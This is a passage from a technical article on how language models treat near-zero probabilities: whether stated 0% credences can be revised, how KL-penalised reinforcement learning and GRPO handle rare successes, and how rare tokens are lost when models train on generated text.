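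A model that answers in whole percentages may keep answering 0% even if it updates correctly on the evidence, because any credence below 0.5% rounds to 0%. Evidence that is 100 times as probable if a claim is true as if it is false would raise a credence of 0.4% to 29%, but it would raise a credence of one in a billion only to one in ten million, which still rounds to 0%. A good experiment would therefore start with claims that a model rates at 0% and add evidence of known strength until the answer changes, or until even a very small prior should have risen above 0.5%.

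When the evidence comes in a new conversation, as in Jhang's experiment, the model's earlier answer of "0%" is not part of the input. The model works out a new probability from the new input and does not multiply the old one by anything, so the stated zero does not prevent revision, although whatever led the model to state it may.

If the first answer stays in the conversation, it becomes part of the evidence in the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that the tested models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. Their confidence across the four options totalled at least 198% when the answers appeared as their own, and as low as 135% when the user supplied them. Together with the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured, this suggests that an earlier "0%" could make later answers lower than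 they would otherwise be.

A stated 0% becomes a true dogmatic zero if software stores the number and updates it by Bayes' rule. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests such a system. A model rates how typical each new piece of evidence would be if the answer to a question were yes, and how typical if it were no. The software combines these ratings with the old probability by Bayes' rule, which leaves a 0% unchanged. In the system's main method, the model instead chooses a new probability at each step, so it can write "30%" after "0%". A developer who prefers to use Bayes' rule can replace a stated zero with a small positive number before the first update.

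## Experiments on training that starts from very small probabilities

Further training, unlike evidence in a prompt, changes a model's weights, and it can turn a response that the model almost never wrote into a common one. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the successful attempts. The model has to produce a success before training can reward it, so a response that it never samples may as well have a probability of zero.

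### What the ideal update does to a zero

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before this training. Let q(y) be the base model's probability for a response y, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × sum over y of π(y) × ln[π(y) / q(y)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution by setting the derivative for each response to zero:

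r(y) − β × (ln[π(y) / q(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. If q(y) is zero, π(y) is zero for any finite reward. Raising it would make the penalty infinite.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic checks, although practical algorithms only approximate it.

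Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The ideal update then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), as a likelihood ratio would. This update is equivalent to about 14 bits of evidence when β is 0.1, and about 144 bits when β is 0.01.

| Chance of a correct answer before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
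| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5 × 10⁻²² | almost 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax keeps every base probability positive, so the case in the last row arises only if something else, such as a mask, removes tokens. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar update as one that only moves probability among existing responses. That restriction is weak when every finite text counts as existing. Some developers periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the current model, which lets the gains compound. Two full rounds at a β of 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.05.

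The formula also implies that rare correct answers should not become less likely. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, which is never below 1. If real training makes some correct answers less likely, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

### Why small probabilities behave like zeros

One thing the formula leaves out is sampling. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

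1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For s = 10⁻⁶ and n = 8,192, this is only 0.8%. With 16 attempts, it is 0.0016%.

GRPO, the most common algorithm for this kind of training, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when every attempt fails, none differs from the average, so the group provides no gradient. For that group, a success rate of one in a million has the same effect on training as a success rate of zero.

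A very small probability of success need not be zero in practice over a whole training run. A run of 3,000 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, makes about 25 million attempts. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, about 25 will succeed, and training can build on them. If the chance is one in 10 billion, the run will probably contain no successes.

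An experimenter who sees only failures can't tell such cases apart either. By the 3/n rule given earlier, 8,192 failures show only that s is probably below 0.037%.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that better algorithms cannot fully remove the need for many samples when training starts from very small probabilities. They studied how many responses an algorithm must sample to come close to the ideal model in a simplified class of softmax models. The minimum grows with the largest ratio between the ideal model's probability for a response and the base model's, unless the penalty keeps the ideal model close to the base model. If the base model gives the only good response a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the ideal model makes it nearly certain, the ratio is about a million. An algorithm that explores deliberately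 can need far fewer scored responses, but it still has to generate the samples.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues measured what reinforcement learning does to rare successes in published models. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which at least one of a fixed number of sampled answers passes the check. They then sort the questions into four groups: those the model solves both before and after training, only after, only before, and at neither point.

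The experiments allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question on most mathematics tests, 1,024 to 16,384 on a set of puzzles called Reasoning Gym, and 1,024 or 2,048 on other subjects. They allowed 256 for OLMo 2 1B.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
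| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR 7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some changes are bound to be luck, because a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will miss it in more than a third of tests of that length. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses. For the second version of ProRL, an even split of the 223 changes would give about 112 losses, and the actual number was 175, far more than chance would explain. For Phi-4, OLMo and OVR, the difference is small enough to be luck.

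The losses occurred even though the trained models were much more reliable on a single attempt. On individual Reasoning Gym tasks, the comparison can change as the number of attempts grows.

| Task | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of attempts | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
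| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On hard graph colouring, training made the model reliably solve questions it had rarely solved before, but it did not solve any new ones. On Boxnet, the ProRL model still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts. On leg counting, the base model overtook the ProRL model as the number of attempts increased.

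Some of the base model's successes after many attempts may be lucky guesses. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts, while the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniformly random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances can matter when a model makes so many attempts.

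The sampling rule could also affect the counts. All attempts used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so a solution that needed a token excluded by top-p had a probability of exactly zero in the test. Even a small drop in a token's probability during training could therefore make a solution impossible to sample, if it was enough for top-p to exclude the token. This probably doesn't explain most of ProRL's losses, because its next-token predictions became more spread out on average, even as its final answers became more concentrated on a few values.

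Wu and colleagues also made a measurement that doesn't rely on sampling. They took reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and calculated the probability each version of the model assigned to it. On AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of Claude's reasoning rose from 1.70 to 2.12. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so a 1,000-token passage with these values would become about 10⁹⁶ times less probable. On the olympiad questions that ProRL had gained, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. These changes match the gains and losses, although the probability of one exact wording is not the probability of solving the problem.

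### Supervised training on the same problems

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the tokens of worked solutions, so the model doesn't have to sample a solution first. The gradient of the log loss is largest on the solution tokens that the model would almost never choose.

Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same dataset for both and allowing 256 attempts per question on six mathematics tests. Across five of the tests, fine-tuning gained 97 questions and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On the sixth, AIME 2024, fine-tuning had no net change and DAPO had a net gain of one question.

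DAPO often did better than fine-tuning when the model had few attempts. On the Minerva test, it solved 40.8% of questions on the first attempt, against 36.0% for fine-tuning. Within 256 attempts, fine-tuning solved 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%. The comparison is not quite equal, because fine-tuning used worked solutions, which contain information that DAPO's marks of right or wrong do not. It still shows that training the same model on the same problems need not shrink the set of problems it can solve.

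Losses also built up during training. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DAPO, the number of olympiad questions gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61.

### Starting from no observed success

Other experiments begin with problems that a model has never been seen to solve. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string by one place and to add 3 to its first digit. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds. Each model could carry out either operation alone, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only completely correct working. In a second condition, Qu first trained the models on 100 examples of combined operations before applying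 GRPO.

| Model | Success before GRPO | After GRPO | Success after 100 examples | After 100 examples and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 0 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0 | 0 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 47.6% | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Gemma had looked the same as the two Qwen models before GRPO, yet it was the only one to improve without examples. The training records may explain why. Before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six just once, its success rate was about 0.005%. At that rate, it would fail all 9,600 attempts on the test problems about 64% of the time. Gemma's success rate was therefore large enough for training to use, even though all its test attempts before GRPO had failed.

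In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way to start training when full successes are too rare. They invented a programming language based on a puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every test problem within 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, but improvement soon stopped, with almost no programs fully correct. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

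This is strong evidence that training can raise a practical zero. It does not show that training can raise an exact zero, because the model's softmax gave every correct program a positive probability from the start. Partial credit worked because the model could already sample steps towards a solution, and those steps were rewarded.

Models can also learn new combinations of skills they already have. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. It removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from training, and the model still learned to produce solutions with that pattern. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a Llama model that learned the component skills before reinforcement learning scored 36.9% on the hardest kind of new problem, compared with 10.5% for a model given supervised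 training on combined problems.

Progress is harder when the model lacks a necessary skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports only weak transfer from basic skills to tasks that also require a new operation. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a limited number of difficult problems. In that case, it raised the share of much longer problems solved within 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points.

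A low starting rate also makes the outcome depend more on chance. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a one-billion-parameter model very early in pretraining. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 2% to 18%, but some early versions of the model did not improve with certain random seeds.

### Protecting rare successes

Even when a group of attempts contains successes, it can miss a rare correct approach. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let μ be the chance that an attempt is correct and τ the chance that it uses the rare correct approach. The probability that a group of N attempts changes the model without including the rare approach is

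(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that no attempt uses the rare approach. The other two remove the cases in which all attempts are correct or all are wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from those. With μ at 50% and τ at 1%, the results are:

| Attempts per group | Chance of an update that misses the rare approach |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

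Such an update raises the probability of the common correct approaches. Because softmax probabilities sum to one, this lowers the probability of other outputs, which can include the rare approach. The total chance of success can therefore rise while a particular correct solution stops appearing in samples. This is one way real training departs from the ideal formula.

Plyusov and colleagues multiply each update by (1 − share of successes)^γ, which shrinks it most when most attempts in the group succeeded. With γ = 1, the multiplier is 1/8 for a group with seven successes out of eight and 7/8 for a group with one. On Qwen2.5-7B, with eight attempts per group, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3% for GRPO and from 69.3% to 72.5% for DAPO.

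Sampling more attempts per problem is the more direct remedy. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and increased the attempts per problem from 16 to 512. Its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and its code score from 52.0 to 54.2. Continuing with 16 attempts took less computing time but raised the scores to only 62.0 and 52.7 after 134 hours. The model trained with 512 attempts had already passed those scores after 98 hours. These modest gains show that the plateau was not a fixed limit, but the scores measure average success, not how many problems became solvable. On a few tests neither method made consistent progress, and the researchers suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for some hard problems.

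In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) protect individual tokens instead. They found that GRPO suppresses words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can begin a new line of reasoning. Rewarding randomness in general did not help, because it also promoted irrelevant words. Their method first applies the min-p rule to exclude tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability. It then penalises the model for letting the unlikely tokens that remain fall towards zero after a failed attempt. On five mathematics tests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 60.2%, 2.7 points better than earlier methods.

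The method protects only moderately small probabilities. If the top token has a probability of 90%, the method treats any token below 1.8% as noise and does not protect it. Most of the tail is below that threshold, including any rare idea that the model has not yet learned to distinguish from nonsense.

### Training on generated text

Rare content can also disappear when each model trains on the previous model's output. In the simplest case, a model estimates word probabilities from raw counts. If a rare word doesn't occur in the generated text, the next model gives it zero probability and can never generate it again. The table shows the chance that the word has been lost, assuming that every generation produces the same amount of text and trains only on the previous generation's text.

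| Expected occurrences in the first generated text | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The word's average probability does not change from one generation to the next. In most histories the word disappears, while in a few it becomes more common.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar loss in neural networks and called it model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a successor on its output, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare content, and later ones produced increasingly repetitive or incoherent text. Keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much milder. They also generated the text with beam search, which favours probable continuations, so chance omissions were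 not the only cause.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers rarely throw away their old data. When they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. They also proved for linear regression that the error then stays below a fixed limit, however many generations follow. In the word-count example, a word in the original text always has a count above zero as long as that text remains in the data. But in a theoretical model by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, adding more generated data with its tail cut off eventually stops reducing the error, at a level that depends on where the cut falls.

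Sampling rules speed up the loss of rare tokens. Token E in the earlier five-token example had a probability of 1%. If each model generates text at temperature 0.5 and its successor learns the resulting probabilities exactly, this probability falls to 0.02% after one generation, 7 × 10⁻⁸ after two, and 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ after three. It is still not exactly zero, but the token is unlikely ever to appear.

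Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes tokens D and E from the first model's generated text. A softmax successor trained on that text will still give them positive probabilities, because training never reaches exactly zero, but the text contains no examples that would raise those probabilities. If the successor uses the same sampling rule, it will not generate D or E as long as they stay outside its top 90%.

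Developers can prevent this by including human text that contains the missing tokens. In the experiment described earlier, top-p at 0.9 would have excluded about 8% of the tokens that people chose, so human writing supplies many examples. Developers can also train the successor on the first model's full probabilities, as in distillation, instead of on text sampled from a truncated distribution. Checking the generated text for errors does not restore the missing tokens, because a checker can only choose among texts that a model has already written.
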